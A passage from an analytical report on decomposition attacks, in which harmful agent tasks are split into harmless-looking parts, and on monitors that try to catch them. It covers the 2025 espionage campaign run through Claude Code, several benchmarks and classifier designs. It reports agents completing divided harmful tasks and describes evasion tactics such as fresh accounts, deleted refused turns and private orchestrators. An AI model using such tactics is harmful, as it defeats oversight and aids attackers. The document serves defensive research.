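$$\text{leakage} = p(a^*\mid h,q)\,\log\frac{p(a^*\mid h,q)}{p(a^*\mid q)}$$

The logarithm measures how much the attacker's confidence has grown. The factor in front of it gives little weight to growth that leaves the attacker unsure. With natural logarithms, a rise from 10% to 90% confidence counts as 1.98, while a rise from 0.1% to 0.9%, also ninefold, counts as only 0.02.

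In the experiment, a small attacking model had to answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry, all of which Llama Guard 3 flagged when they were asked directly. The attacking model wrote sub-questions for a larger model, and Llama Guard checked each sub-question and answer. The attacking model then used the answers it received to answer the original questions.

With Mistral 7B as the attacker, leakage from the sub-questions was 0.95 on biology, compared with 0.43 for PAIR, an automated jailbreak. Llama Guard also flagged the sub-questions less often, raising an average of 0.34 flags per decomposition attack and 1.15 per jailbreak attack, with about six exchanges in each. On chemistry, the sub-questions from Mistral 7B leaked more than PAIR, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

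Multiple-choice questions make the attacker's job easier because the right answer is already on the list. Picking it out also takes far less ability than making a weapon. The experiment is therefore better evidence that filters miss this kind of leakage than that the leakage would enable serious harm.

Glukhov and colleagues also prove that preventing the leakage has a drawback. Suppose a filter without memory keeps the expected leakage from each reply below $\varepsilon$. The total over $k$ replies is then at most $k\varepsilon$ plus a term for how the replies depend on one another. If that term is zero, a developer who wants to keep the total below some limit has to set $\varepsilon$ to that limit divided by $k$.

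One way to do this is to answer sensitive requests only some of the time and otherwise return nothing. The share of requests the model can answer is $\varepsilon$ divided by the leakage from the most revealing possible reply. Suppose that reply would leak 0.5 and the developer wants to limit total leakage to 0.5 over the 52 calls in the web shop's security check. The model could then answer only one sensitive request in 52, which would make it useless as an agent for that work.

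This is a worst-case guarantee, because it treats every reply as if it could be the most revealing one. Practical safeguards can accept more risk and restrict honest users less. A more general result in the paper gives an upper limit on how much an honest user can learn through any such filter. The limit is tighter the closer the user's question is to a forbidden one, so a vaccine researcher would lose more than someone who sells ceramics.

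The same problem came up earlier in data privacy. Organizations used to remove names from datasets before releasing them. Each remaining detail was harmless alone, as each answer is here, but people could still identify individuals by combining those details with outside information.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a real attack that used decomposition. In September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code against about 30 organizations, including technology companies and government agencies. The hackers broke into a few of these organizations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

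The hackers built a framework in which Claude divided each attack into technical jobs, such as scanning for vulnerabilities and checking whether credentials worked, and assigned them to subagents. Anthropic says each job appeared legitimate on its own. The subagents did not have the context showing that the jobs were part of an attack.

Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80 to 90 percent of the hackers' tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the next step.

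But the hackers also falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key" to getting Claude to take part. Scanning a server can be routine, but in one example Claude also created a hidden account for getting back into a database, which is hard to explain without a claim of permission. The campaign therefore doesn't show how far the hackers would have got just by dividing up the task.

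Anthropic eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity. At its peak, the campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic then spent ten days mapping the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Only Anthropic has these records, and it might not have noticed a campaign that divided its work more carefully or ran more slowly.

The case also shows that a developer's rules partly determine which tasks an attacker can divide. Fable 5's block on penetration testing leaves an attacker fewer permitted subtasks to combine into a break-in, but it also stops the shop owner's login subagent.

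### DecompBench

Kothamasu and colleagues built a benchmark, DecompBench, to measure how well decomposition works on agents. Earlier benchmarks mostly contain harmful tasks written for other purposes, and some don't divide cleanly, so the researchers designed their own tasks to be divisible.

The researchers wrote 101 templates for harmful schemes, such as tampering with audit records, stealing data or harassing an employee. Each template is a diagram of steps, with arrows showing which steps need the results of others. Software filled in the steps from a list of 335 ordinary actions, such as querying a database or posting a message. GPT-4o then turned each completed diagram into a plain request for the harmful result. After the researchers checked the output, they had 253 tasks, which run on test copies of common office systems, including a database, a code repository and a file store.

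GPT-4o also divided the tasks. Like a real attacker, it had only the harmful request and a description of the systems. It produced an average of six subtasks per task and tried to keep each action separate from the details that would make it harmful.

Each agent got every task in both forms. For the divided form, the researchers cleared the agent's history after each subtask, so only its changes to the systems carried over. This imitates an attacker who uses a new account for each subtask.

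| Agent | Whole tasks refused | Divided tasks refused | Whole tasks completed | Divided tasks completed |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% | 0% | 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% | 0% | 68.1% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% | 0% | 64.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% | 2.8% | 53.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% | 0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% | 0% | 42.7% |
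| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% | 15.7% | 32.0% |

A divided task counts as refused if the agent declined any of its subtasks. The agents therefore refused an even smaller share of subtasks. If refusals were independent and every task had six subtasks, Opus 5's 14.6% refusal rate for divided tasks would mean it refused about 2.6% of subtasks.

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer divided tasks than the smaller models, but refusals don't explain most of their failures. About a quarter of Opus 5's failures involved a refusal. In the rest, it tried and made mistakes, which the researchers attribute partly to overthinking. A later version that made fewer mistakes could complete more of these harmful tasks even with the same safeguards.

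The researchers also gave the 1,522 subtasks to three guard models, Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, without surrounding context. The guards labelled 96.5% to 97.3% of them benign. This is weak evidence by itself, because open guard models miss so much harm in agents' work. But one person labelled a random sample of 150 subtasks and agreed with each guard on at least 94% of them.

Each guard flagged roughly 41 to 53 subtasks. If every flag fell in a different task, each guard would have flagged part of 16% to 21% of the 253 tasks. A system that stopped the whole run after a single flag could therefore stop at most about a fifth of these attacks, and it would also stop every honest run that received a flag.

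Some of the subtasks conceal harm. The decomposer could store a harmful instruction under a neutral description in one subtask and refer to it in a later one. A safeguard that read the stored instruction might recognize it as harmful. In such cases, the benchmark tests how well agents notice disguised harm, which is a different problem from recognizing a harmful task whose parts are all acceptable.

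The benchmark doesn't measure how many harmful tasks divide this neatly, because the researchers chose ones that do. It also uses test systems, where no employee will notice a strange database entry and report it. GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 each had only one run, so small differences between them may be due to chance. But results for the three agents with repeated runs varied by only a few points between runs, far less than the drop in refusals.

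The tasks also aren't typical of what production classifiers screen for. Audit tampering and financial crime make up nearly half of them, while the classifiers Anthropic describes in most detail cover cybersecurity and biology. The study doesn't report classifier blocks separately from refusals by the model. Its results are probably best read as a test of the models' own judgment.

### Dividing a task within one conversation

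Dividing a harmful task can also work against an agent that remembers the earlier parts, so forgetting is not the whole problem. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) spread harmful tasks over several turns of one conversation, so the agent kept its history. Their benchmark, MT-AgentRisk, contains 365 tasks with about three turns each. Across the six models tested, this raised the success rate by an average of 16 percentage points. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, it rose by 27 points, to 72%.

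Only 30.4% of these attacks divide the task into parts. The others keep the harmful task intact and disguise it, for example with a harmless-sounding name. Both kinds succeeded about equally often. The average increase therefore doesn't measure the effect of decomposition alone, although both kinds aim to keep the harm out of any single message.

Li and colleagues also tried longer conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 70 of the tasks. Dividing the tasks into more turns raised the success rate, but so did adding simple, unrelated jobs between the original turns. Part of the effect may therefore come from the length of the conversation, which makes it harder for the model to keep track of what the requests are leading to.

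Kothamasu and colleagues ran three of their agents on MT-AgentRisk for comparison:

| Agent | Benchmark | Refusals, whole to divided | Completed, whole to divided |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5 mini | MT-AgentRisk | 46.0% to 24.4% | 32.6% to 48.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | DecompBench | 88.3% to 5.7% | 0% to 68.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | MT-AgentRisk | 54.5% to 19.5% | 31.8% to 44.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | DecompBench | 90.4% to 6.2% | 0% to 68.1% |
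| Qwen3-Coder-30B | MT-AgentRisk | 20.3% to 7.4% | 29.6% to 50.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | DecompBench | 23.8% to 1.8% | 15.7% to 32.0% |

Division had a much larger effect on GPT-5 mini and Haiku 4.5 in DecompBench. The cleared history may explain some of this, but DecompBench's whole tasks are also more obviously harmful, harder to complete and easier to divide. Running the same subtasks with and without the history would be the best test of memory's role.

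Some evidence suggests that models miss harm they have enough information to recognize. Li and colleagues developed a defense called ToolShield, in which an agent tries out its tools in a test environment and writes notes about what could go wrong. With these notes, the success rate of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 72% to 22%, and the model refused none of 170 harmless tasks. The notes contain nothing about the user's purpose, so the conversation must have held enough evidence to expose most of the attacks. An agent with a cleared history would have less evidence.

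LlamaFirewall, which checks prompts and actions from outside the model, lowered the success rate by only about 3 points in a smaller comparison. Other researchers are working on monitors that follow the sequence of turns. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) describes one such monitor.

### Orchestrators divide tasks anyway

Many agent systems routinely divide tasks. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (2026) points out that delegation is a default feature of both Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A user's task can therefore be divided even if the user knows nothing about decomposition attacks.

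A malicious insider can also divide a harmful task into a series of routine-looking work tickets. *MOSAIC-Bench* (2026) tests nine coding agents on this scenario. In it, the agent follows the tickets one at a time, and the finished software contains a weakness that the insider can exploit.

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai et al., 2026) measured the effect of delegation on 300 computer tasks. The danger in these tasks comes from their content or surroundings, such as a phishing site or a confidential file. The users are honest, so the study doesn't test misuse, but it shows how dividing a task affects a model's judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took a harmful action in 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone, and in 92.7% when it carried out instructions from GPT-5 as the orchestrator.

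To find out why, the researchers took 43 tasks that Claude had refused when working alone but that the two models had carried out together. When they ran Claude alone on the original instructions again, 27.9% of the tasks ended in harm. When they gave Claude all of the orchestrator's subtasks in a single list, 79.1% did. The researchers had picked tasks on which the team did badly, so the gap would probably be smaller on an average task.

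Claude missed the danger even when it could see every subtask. When the researchers asked it to infer the user's original request from the list and then ran the inferred request, 86.1% of the tasks ended in harm. The orchestrator had apparently removed something that even the combined subtasks did not contain.

Dividing tasks into smaller parts made the problem worse. The orchestrator refused 15 of 80 tasks when it had to describe the whole job in one instruction, but only 5 when each instruction could cover no more than two steps. The model carrying out the instructions refused one or two tasks in every setting.

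*Delegated Misalignment* comes closer to misuse, since its users openly ask for something harmful. The researchers tested six models on 49 hazardous requests, first with each model working alone and then with one copy delegating to another. DeepSeek-V3.2 fully complied with 31% of the requests when working alone, while in pairs the subagent fully carried out its instructions in 78% of cases.

That comparison overstates the harm for some models, because it counts a subagent's work as full execution even if the orchestrator had rewritten the instruction to make it harmless. GPT-5's full-execution rate rose from 22% to 37%, although its orchestrator passed on an openly harmful purpose in only 2% of cases. Some of those subagents may have completed a harmless version of the job. But when GPT-5's subagents had tools, they made malicious tool calls in 35% of the tasks, so the rewriting didn't remove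 all of the harm.

The researchers also pressured the orchestrators to deliver results. Without that pressure, DeepSeek's figure fell to 47%, while GPT-5's stayed about the same.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, fully complied with 20% of the requests when working alone, but its subagents fully carried out only 4%. As an orchestrator, it refused 71% of the requests outright. It could do so because an orchestrator receives the whole request before dividing it, whereas the agent in DecompBench never does. An unskilled attacker who types a harmful request into an agent product still has to get it past an orchestrator that might refuse.

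An attacker can avoid this obstacle by using a permissive open model as the orchestrator and sending only the subtasks to a stronger model. The stronger model then faces the same problem as the agents in DecompBench.

### Does an attacker who can plan the division need help?

Someone who can divide an attack into harmless-looking parts might already know enough to carry it out without AI. If so, blocking the parts would prevent very little harm.

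As a control, DecompBench tested a small Llama 3.1 model, with its refusal training removed, on the undivided tasks. The model refused none of the 253 tasks but completed none of them either, and it passed only 5.9% of the individual checks used to measure progress. An attacker whose agent complies but is too weak to do the tasks would therefore gain a lot from access to a more capable one.

The control didn't test the small model on the divided tasks, which are easier, so the model might have completed some of them. GPT-4o also did all the planning, so the control can't show that an unskilled attacker could divide a task well.

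Other results help fill the second gap by showing that attackers can have a model do the planning, including an open one that no company monitors. In DecompBench, GPT-4o divided the tasks by following a written prompt, with no human expert planning each one. Li and colleagues found that Qwen3-Coder, an open model, could also produce effective attacks for MT-AgentRisk. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, Mixtral improved its own results by deciding what to ask a stronger model.

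Even an expert may want help with the labour. Jones and colleagues argue that combining models gives attackers an advantage when they want to automate the work or when the models can do things that people can't. The espionage campaign is an example of automation. Its operators could presumably have done much of the hacking themselves, but not against 30 organizations with so little human effort.

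The objection is more convincing when the attacker isn't an expert, because choosing the right questions can be the hardest part of a scientific problem. The small models in the biology experiment chose useful questions, but they already had a list of possible answers. These studies haven't shown that a novice with a weak model could divide a long laboratory project well enough to complete it.

Attackers can also use models whose weights anyone can download. One of these, GLM-5.3, completed 53% of DecompBench's divided tasks, more than either Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, though the best closed model completed 68%. If the closed models had blocked every divided task, an attacker running GLM-5.3 privately could still have completed about half of them.

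## Should a safeguard judge each call or the whole trajectory?

A safeguard generally works best when it judges each step before it happens and takes the earlier steps into account. A single step often doesn't reveal its purpose, and a verdict on a finished run comes too late to stop any of its steps.

Each call an agent makes already contains its conversation so far, so judging a single call can include judging earlier steps. On the login subagent's eighteenth call in the web shop, a safeguard could judge only the newest command or all eighteen steps. But the whole trajectory consists of 52 calls by an orchestrator and four subagents, and no single call contains all of them.

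### The case for judging single steps

A check on one step takes little time and compute because there is little to read, and it can stop a command before the harness runs it. This is especially valuable for actions nobody can undo, such as sending stolen data to an outside address. The check also intrudes less on users, because the company can discard the text right afterward and a reviewer who investigates a flag reads one command instead of a day of someone's work.

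GitHub Next's *Canary* describes a check of this kind, which screens outside text, such as a change to a software package, before an agent reads it. Three inexpensive models can each output only a vote of "harmful" or "harmless". Two matching votes decide, and the check blocks the text if there is no clear result. On 295 harmful and 295 harmless inputs, the best combination of inexpensive models missed four harmful inputs and blocked no harmless ones.

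GitHub Next designed Canary for malicious packages and prompt injection, where the text itself contains the harm. When a person misuses an agent, the harm may not be in any one piece of text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested monitors on agent runs in which a user had split a harmful task into a series of requests. A monitor that read only the agent's latest message still flagged 78% of the harmful runs, while flagging at most 10% of the harmless ones. It probably did so well because the agents often took an openly harmful step. By contrast, the subtasks that Kothamasu and colleagues wrote for DecompBench rarely look harmful, and guard models labelled nearly all of them benign.

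### What the sequence adds

In one run from the benchmark by Pramod and colleagues, an agent drafts a phishing email to trick people into revealing their passwords, sends it, collects the passwords, logs in with them and emails the stolen data to the attacker. Someone might want such a draft for staff training, and logging in is routine. Only the full sequence of steps, in order, rules out these innocent explanations.

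Context can also show that a suspicious-looking step is legitimate. A command that tries predictable password-reset links looks like part of a break-in, unless earlier steps show the agent repairing the reset page on a test server, in which case it looks like a check that the repair worked. *TwinGate* (2026) cites earlier benchmarking which found that safeguards without any history miss harmful intent when users spread it over several requests, and also flag complicated but legitimate work.

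*StepSafe* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 327 pairs of runs. Each pair had one safe and one unsafe run of the same task. The model flagged both runs in 55% of the pairs and judged both correctly in 36%. After the researchers trained it to judge each step together with its history, it judged both correctly in 75.5%.

Part of that training used the monitor's own false alarms. When the monitor repeatedly stopped harmless steps for the same reason, it had to write a rule explaining why such steps are harmless. The researchers kept a rule only if it classified as harmless at least half of a sample of those false alarms and none of the similar steps that were actual violations.

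### Monitors that follow a run

The simplest way to use the sequence is to give a monitor the conversation so far whenever a new message arrives and have it rate how likely the user is to have a harmful goal. Yueh-Han Chen, Joshi and colleagues proposed such a monitor in *Monitoring decomposition attacks in LLMs with lightweight sequential monitors* (2025).

Suppose a user asks an agent to list a company's staff, write an email about a password update, build a login page with the company's logo and send the email to everyone on the list. On a scale from 1 to 10, the monitor might rate the conversation 1 after the first request, then 3, 6 and 9. With a threshold of 7, it would stop the agent before the email went out.

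Pramod and colleagues turned the 2025 paper's dataset into agent runs, 582 harmful and 583 harmless. Gemma 4, an open model from Google, played the agent and made up the tools' replies. The researchers then compared the 2025 monitor's prompts with other designs, with Gemma 4 also acting as the monitor. In the table, a flag is "in time" if it comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the user's goal.

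| What the monitor reads | What it judges | Harmful runs flagged | First flag in time |
| --- | --- | ---: | ---: |
| The agent's latest message | The latest action | 78% | 33% |
| Messages from the user and tools so far (2025 design, with step-by-step reasoning) | Whether the goal is harmful | 95% | 26% |
| The whole conversation so far | The intent of all the requests together | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation so far | The latest action | 94% | 43% |
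| Quotations that a model picks from the conversation | The quotations | 93% | 50% |

All of these results allow up to 10% of harmless runs to be flagged. History clearly helped detection, and the 2025 design still worked well on full agent runs. The 2025 monitor needs one model call for every message from the user or a tool, while the version with quotations needs two for every message from the agent.

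For a long run, a monitor can read a summary instead. *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents* (2025) tested a method that summarizes individual interactions, then combines the summaries into a report on the overall pattern. It worked better than having the monitor reason step by step about the run, and the gain was larger with Claude Sonnet 4 than with the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Monitors in the study typically succeeded on 65% to 85% of computer tasks, which is too unreliable for the only safeguard, according to the paper. Newer models may do better.

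A monitor can also do more than allow or block. The one by Gu and colleagues can let the agent continue, ask for clarification or stop it. Its training favors asking when the first sign of risk appears, and stopping the agent by the last step at which that still prevents the harm. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (2026) describes a monitor whose options at each turn range from doing nothing, to probing the user's intent, to refusing outright. Questions help most when the user is honest, since a thief could also claim to own the test server.

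Other systems work inside a model. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) describes one that condenses evidence from the conversation into a compact internal representation before each action. If a user spreads a destructive command over three turns, the system can steer the agent to end the task instead of running the command. *Agent Safety From Within* scores a trajectory from a model's internal states instead of generating a written label, as an ordinary guard model does.

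### Flags that come too early or too late

Pramod and colleagues define the "harm window" as the period in which a flag counts as timely. In the phishing run, the window opens at message 25, when the agent commits to sending the email, and closes at message 68, when it mails the stolen data.

Most of the numbers in the table that seem to show late detection come from early flags. The monitor that judged the combined intent caught 96% of harmful runs, but only 17% inside the window. It had usually flagged the user's message just before the agent's first harmful commitment, which is a good time for a misuse safeguard to step in. Other early flags are more worrying because they landed on preparatory steps that caused no harm themselves. In one of the 21 early flags that the researchers inspected, nothing harmful had appeared yet.

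The window ends late enough that a flag at message 67 of the phishing run counts as in time, although the agent has already stolen the passwords and used them. The timing figures are also somewhat optimistic, because the researchers picked the thresholds on the same runs they scored. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the share of flags in time fell by about 12 percentage points on average. The start of the window is a matter of judgment. When two models marked it in 40 runs, they chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of them.

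Monitors also flagged test runs in which the agent refused at the point where it would otherwise have done something harmful. With most models, monitors that judged the agent's actions flagged 28% to 48% of these runs. Blocking such a run achieves nothing because the agent has already refused, but a company might still want to review an account that keeps making such requests.

Gu and colleagues compared how often monitors missed the last chance to prevent harm with how often they left safe runs alone:

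| Monitor | Unsafe runs not stopped in time | Safe runs never flagged |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18.0% | 82.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22.2% | 88.5% |
| StepSafe (8B) | 21.7% | 74.8% |
| StepGuard | 32.7% | 78.5% |
| AgentDoG | 8.2% | 41.3% |
| ShieldAgent | 4.7% | 34.7% |

AgentDoG and ShieldAgent judge whole trajectories. In one comparison, they let very little harm through but also interrupted most of the safe runs. The scoring put them at a disadvantage, because a run counted as flagged if a monitor flagged any step, and these two were trained to judge finished runs. The test runs also cover agent safety in general, not just misuse.

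Anthropic's safeguards for Fable 5 had the opposite problem on ExploitBench, where they flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. In each run, the model had up to 300 turns to build a working exploit for one of 41 known flaws. Anthropic doesn't report how far the runs had got when they were flagged. With the safeguards off, the same model could make the engine run arbitrary code for more than half of the flaws, but it had all 300 turns to do so.

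Fable 5 may not have built much of an exploit in less than a tenth of its turns, but the attacker keeps whatever it built. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 offers no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8, because the classifiers reliably stop it and Opus takes over. That conclusion might not hold if Opus can build on Fable's early work. Researchers could check by letting Opus continue from where Fable was flagged and comparing its results with those it gets from scratch.

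Many useful jobs also take fewer than 27 turns. The login subagent finishes in 18 calls, and none of the other agents in the web shop makes more than 12. If a safeguard always needed 27 turns of evidence from one conversation, it would never flag any of these agents. But 27 is an average for one difficult task, and a cruder attack might trigger the safeguards sooner.

A monitor could try to predict violations. *SafetyDrift* (2026) sorts the moments of an agent's run into states and uses earlier runs to estimate how likely each state is to lead to a violation. Its monitor gave warning 3.7 steps ahead on average, with a detection rate of 94.7% and a false-positive rate of 11.8%. In some kinds of task, the paper reports a sharp point of no return, after which a warning would be of little use. It studies agents that drift into unsafe behavior, so the method may do worse against a person who deliberately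 keeps every step ordinary. Acting on predictions would also stop some people who would never have done anything wrong.

### What six suspicious steps can prove

Suppose one run in 10,000 is misuse, and a run contains six independent steps that are each twice as likely in misuse as in honest work. The probability that this run is misuse is only about 0.6%. If each step is four times as likely in misuse, the probability is about 29%.

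The calculation is easiest with odds. Before any evidence, the odds of misuse are 1 to 9,999. Each step multiplies them by the same ratio $r$, so after $n$ steps

$$\text{odds of misuse} = \frac{r^n}{9999}$$

With $r=2$ and $n=6$, the odds are 64 to 9,999. With $r=4$, they are 4,096 to 9,999.

| Suspicious steps | Each twice as likely in misuse | Each four times as likely |
| ---: | ---: | ---: |
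| 1 | 0.02% | 0.04% |
| 3 | 0.08% | 0.6% |
| 6 | 0.6% | 29% |
| 10 | 9% | 99% |

If a safeguard blocks every run that reaches a 0.6% probability of misuse, it stops about 156 honest users for each person misusing the agent. If it blocks at 29%, it stops two or three. Blocking at 0.6% only makes sense if missing one case of misuse is more than 156 times as bad as stopping one honest user, which could well be true of work on a biological weapon but is hard to argue for an ordinary test of a login page.

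Review needs less certainty than blocking, because honest users can keep working while it happens. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each run, finding one case of misuse takes about 26 hours when 0.6% of the reviewed runs are misuse, and 34 minutes when 29% are. But an agent that is being misused can also keep working during review, so review works better against repeated misuse than against a single theft.

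Steps are rarely independent in practice. A penetration tester who scans a server will usually also try its login page and write down what worked, so the later steps add little evidence. If three of the six steps follow almost automatically from the other three, whatever the purpose, only three count as evidence. At a ratio of four, the probability then falls from 29% to 0.6%. A monitor that adds up suspicion for every step would therefore greatly overestimate the probability of misuse by people whose honest work consists of suspicious-looking steps.

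Steps can also lower the odds of misuse. Suppose that, after the six steps, the agent repairs the hole it found, and that this is half as likely in misuse as in legitimate work. The probability of misuse then falls from 29% to 17%. An attacker who knows how the monitor works could make a repair just to look legitimate, so the monitor should give such a step much weight only if taking it would hinder the attacker.

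The same arithmetic applies to the benchmark results. If one run in 10,000 is harmful, a monitor that flags 96% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones would flag roughly 1,050 harmless runs for each harmful one it caught. It could serve as a first filter, but it shouldn't block anyone by itself.

Sequential hypothesis tests add up evidence until it justifies an alarm, but they may not be worth the trouble. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues found that a simple alarm threshold, calibrated to limit the risk of errors, was competitive with monitors based on these tests. They tested it on mathematical reasoning and on attempts to elicit harmful output, so it isn't clear how well the result carries over to long agent runs.

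### How much of the run should a monitor read?

Giving a monitor more text can make it less accurate. In Google's study, the probe that averaged its scores missed nearly every attack buried in program code. Pramod and colleagues cite research on sabotage by agents in which monitors often did better with less information. An attacker can exploit this by mixing harmless requests into a harmful task. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that gathering too many requests can also cause false positives, since unrelated harmless requests may look harmful together.

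Claude Code's auto mode shows how a developer can choose what a monitor reads. In this mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions in place of the user. Anthropic built it to catch actions the user didn't intend, such as deleting the wrong files, not to catch users who intend harm. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something, and removes tool results because they may contain planted instructions.

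The classifier did worse on Anthropic's test of unwanted actions when its input included the explanations and results. Given only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Adding the users' messages let it approve those requested actions.

The same selection would have mixed effects on misuse. Without tool results, the attack strings in the log subagent's server records would not reach the classifier, which would prevent the kind of block Hugging Face ran into. But a malicious user could claim permission for a break-in in their messages. Even with honest users, judging permission is the hardest part of the task for auto mode's classifier. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, it had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to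 it.

Session length alone doesn't seem to make a monitor less effective if its input is well chosen. In Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks, and each received one clearly dangerous command to approve or reject. Auto mode blocked 89% of these commands, and its rate stayed flat as sessions grew longer. The testers rejected 13.6% overall, and their rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

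Giving the classifier relevant facts can help more than showing it more of the transcript. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, found attacks that got past auto mode, Anthropic gave the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. In the web shop, the equivalent would be a reliable record of who controls the test server, which even the full transcript can't provide.

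Shortening a trajectory can remove details that a reviewer needs. A reviewer who reads only that the login subagent "checked password security" can't tell whether it read some code or broke into an account, or whether it touched the live site. A summary should keep the exact target, the commands that changed something and any claim of permission. Selected quotations keep the original wording, which may be one reason they did well in the benchmark, but the model that selects them can still leave out an important sentence.

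Rereading everything also gets expensive. If every call adds $m$ tokens and a monitor rereads the whole conversation each time, a run of $n$ calls requires it to process

$$m\,\frac{n(n+1)}{2}$$

tokens. At 2,000 new tokens per call, the login subagent's 18 calls come to 342,000 tokens, compared with 36,000 if the monitor reads each part once. For a run of 500 calls, the total is about 250 million tokens, compared with one million. Storing earlier results reduces this cost, and a probe avoids most of it.

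### Checks when a subagent starts and finishes

A monitor that follows one conversation can't follow a job that several subagents share. In Anthropic's auto mode, a classifier therefore reviews each instruction the orchestrator gives a subagent and can refuse it before the subagent starts. The review happens this early because the instruction takes the place of the user's message in the subagent's conversation, which makes the task look fully authorized.

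When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews everything it did. This can catch a subagent that started with a harmless task but then followed instructions planted in a file. If the classifier flags a problem at this stage, it keeps the result and adds a warning for the orchestrator.

For the ceramics shop, a similar check against misuse could compare the instruction to the login subagent with the owner's request. She asked for a security check on a test copy of the site, and the instruction names the staging server, so the two match. The check could also recover her reason for asking, which the orchestrator had left out. If a user had openly asked for a way into a competitor's shop, the check would still include that request, even if the orchestrator had reworded it in neutral terms.

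The check on what a subagent returns would need to be stricter than auto mode's. An orchestrator working for an honest user has good reason to heed a warning, but if the user wants the stolen passwords, a warning attached to them won't help much, and the safeguard would have to withhold the result. Even then, the subagent has already run its commands, so this check can only stop the next subagent from using what the last one found.

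Handoff checks also work only if the company runs the harness or at least receives both sides of the handoff. If an attacker runs the orchestrator privately and sends Claude only the subtasks, each subtask looks as if a user wrote it, and the company has no earlier request to compare it with.

An attacker with a private harness also controls the history inside each conversation, so a safeguard can't rely on that history being complete. If a safeguard blocks a call because the earlier turns look suspicious, the attacker can delete those turns and continue. Honest developers also delete turns, because Anthropic advises them to remove the turn that caused a refusal. The automated attacker in Anthropic's tests can go back to an earlier point after each block and try another approach. Fable 5.1 resisted this attacker about as well as Fable 5 did, so the tactic doesn't make the safeguards useless.

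### Combining the two levels

Several systems, including Fable 5.1's probe and second-stage classifier and auto mode, already combine a quick check of everything with a slower check of a few cases. Auto mode allows file reads and edits inside the project without a classifier call. It runs a fast yes-or-no filter on riskier actions, and the classifier reasons at length only about those the filter flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the fast filter alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the full system blocked 0.4%. But the second stage also raised the miss rate on the 52 real cases of overstepping from 6.6% to 17%.

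The table shows one way a misuse safeguard could divide the work on the web shop. The combination is hypothetical, but most of its parts exist.

| When | What the safeguard reads | What it can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| On every call | The model's activations | Pass the call on for a closer check |
| Before a risky command | That agent's conversation so far | Stop the command |
| When a subagent starts | The owner's request and the new instruction | Refuse the instruction or add missing context |
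| When a subagent finishes | Everything the subagent did | Withhold the result |
| After a suspicious run | A summary of all the agents' work | Send the run to a reviewer |

This uses far fewer tokens than having a separate monitor reread every conversation on every call, which would take about 686,000 tokens for the 52 calls. Suppose the login subagent runs a risky command on every second call from its eighth to its eighteenth, and no other agent runs any. Checking those six commands takes 156,000 tokens, checking the four finished subagents takes 92,000, and checking their instructions takes perhaps 4,000. The total is 252,000 tokens, a little over a third of the 686,000. The run needs a full review only if one of these checks finds something.

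The design also lets the response match the strength of the evidence. A 0.6% chance of misuse could justify a closer automated check, which delays the shop owner by a few seconds. Human review might require a higher probability, and blocking might require an even higher one, unless the next command could do serious, irreversible damage.

All of these checks can still fail if the run doesn't contain the whole task. Anthropic reports that Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards. In ten sessions, the testers divided an exploit into requests that Anthropic's rules allow, such as fixes with tests to verify them, and never revealed the target or the overall goal. When they did state the goal, the safeguards blocked the request. Four of the ten sessions produced a working exploit, and in those four a less capable model supplied the critical steps.

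In one of those four sessions, Fable 5.1 had written components in separate conversations. Connecting those conversations would have given Anthropic more of the components, but not the ones the other model wrote. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can also spread a task over many accounts, where a monitor that scores one agent's context at a time can't detect it.

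## Can a safeguard look beyond one trajectory to the account or person behind it?

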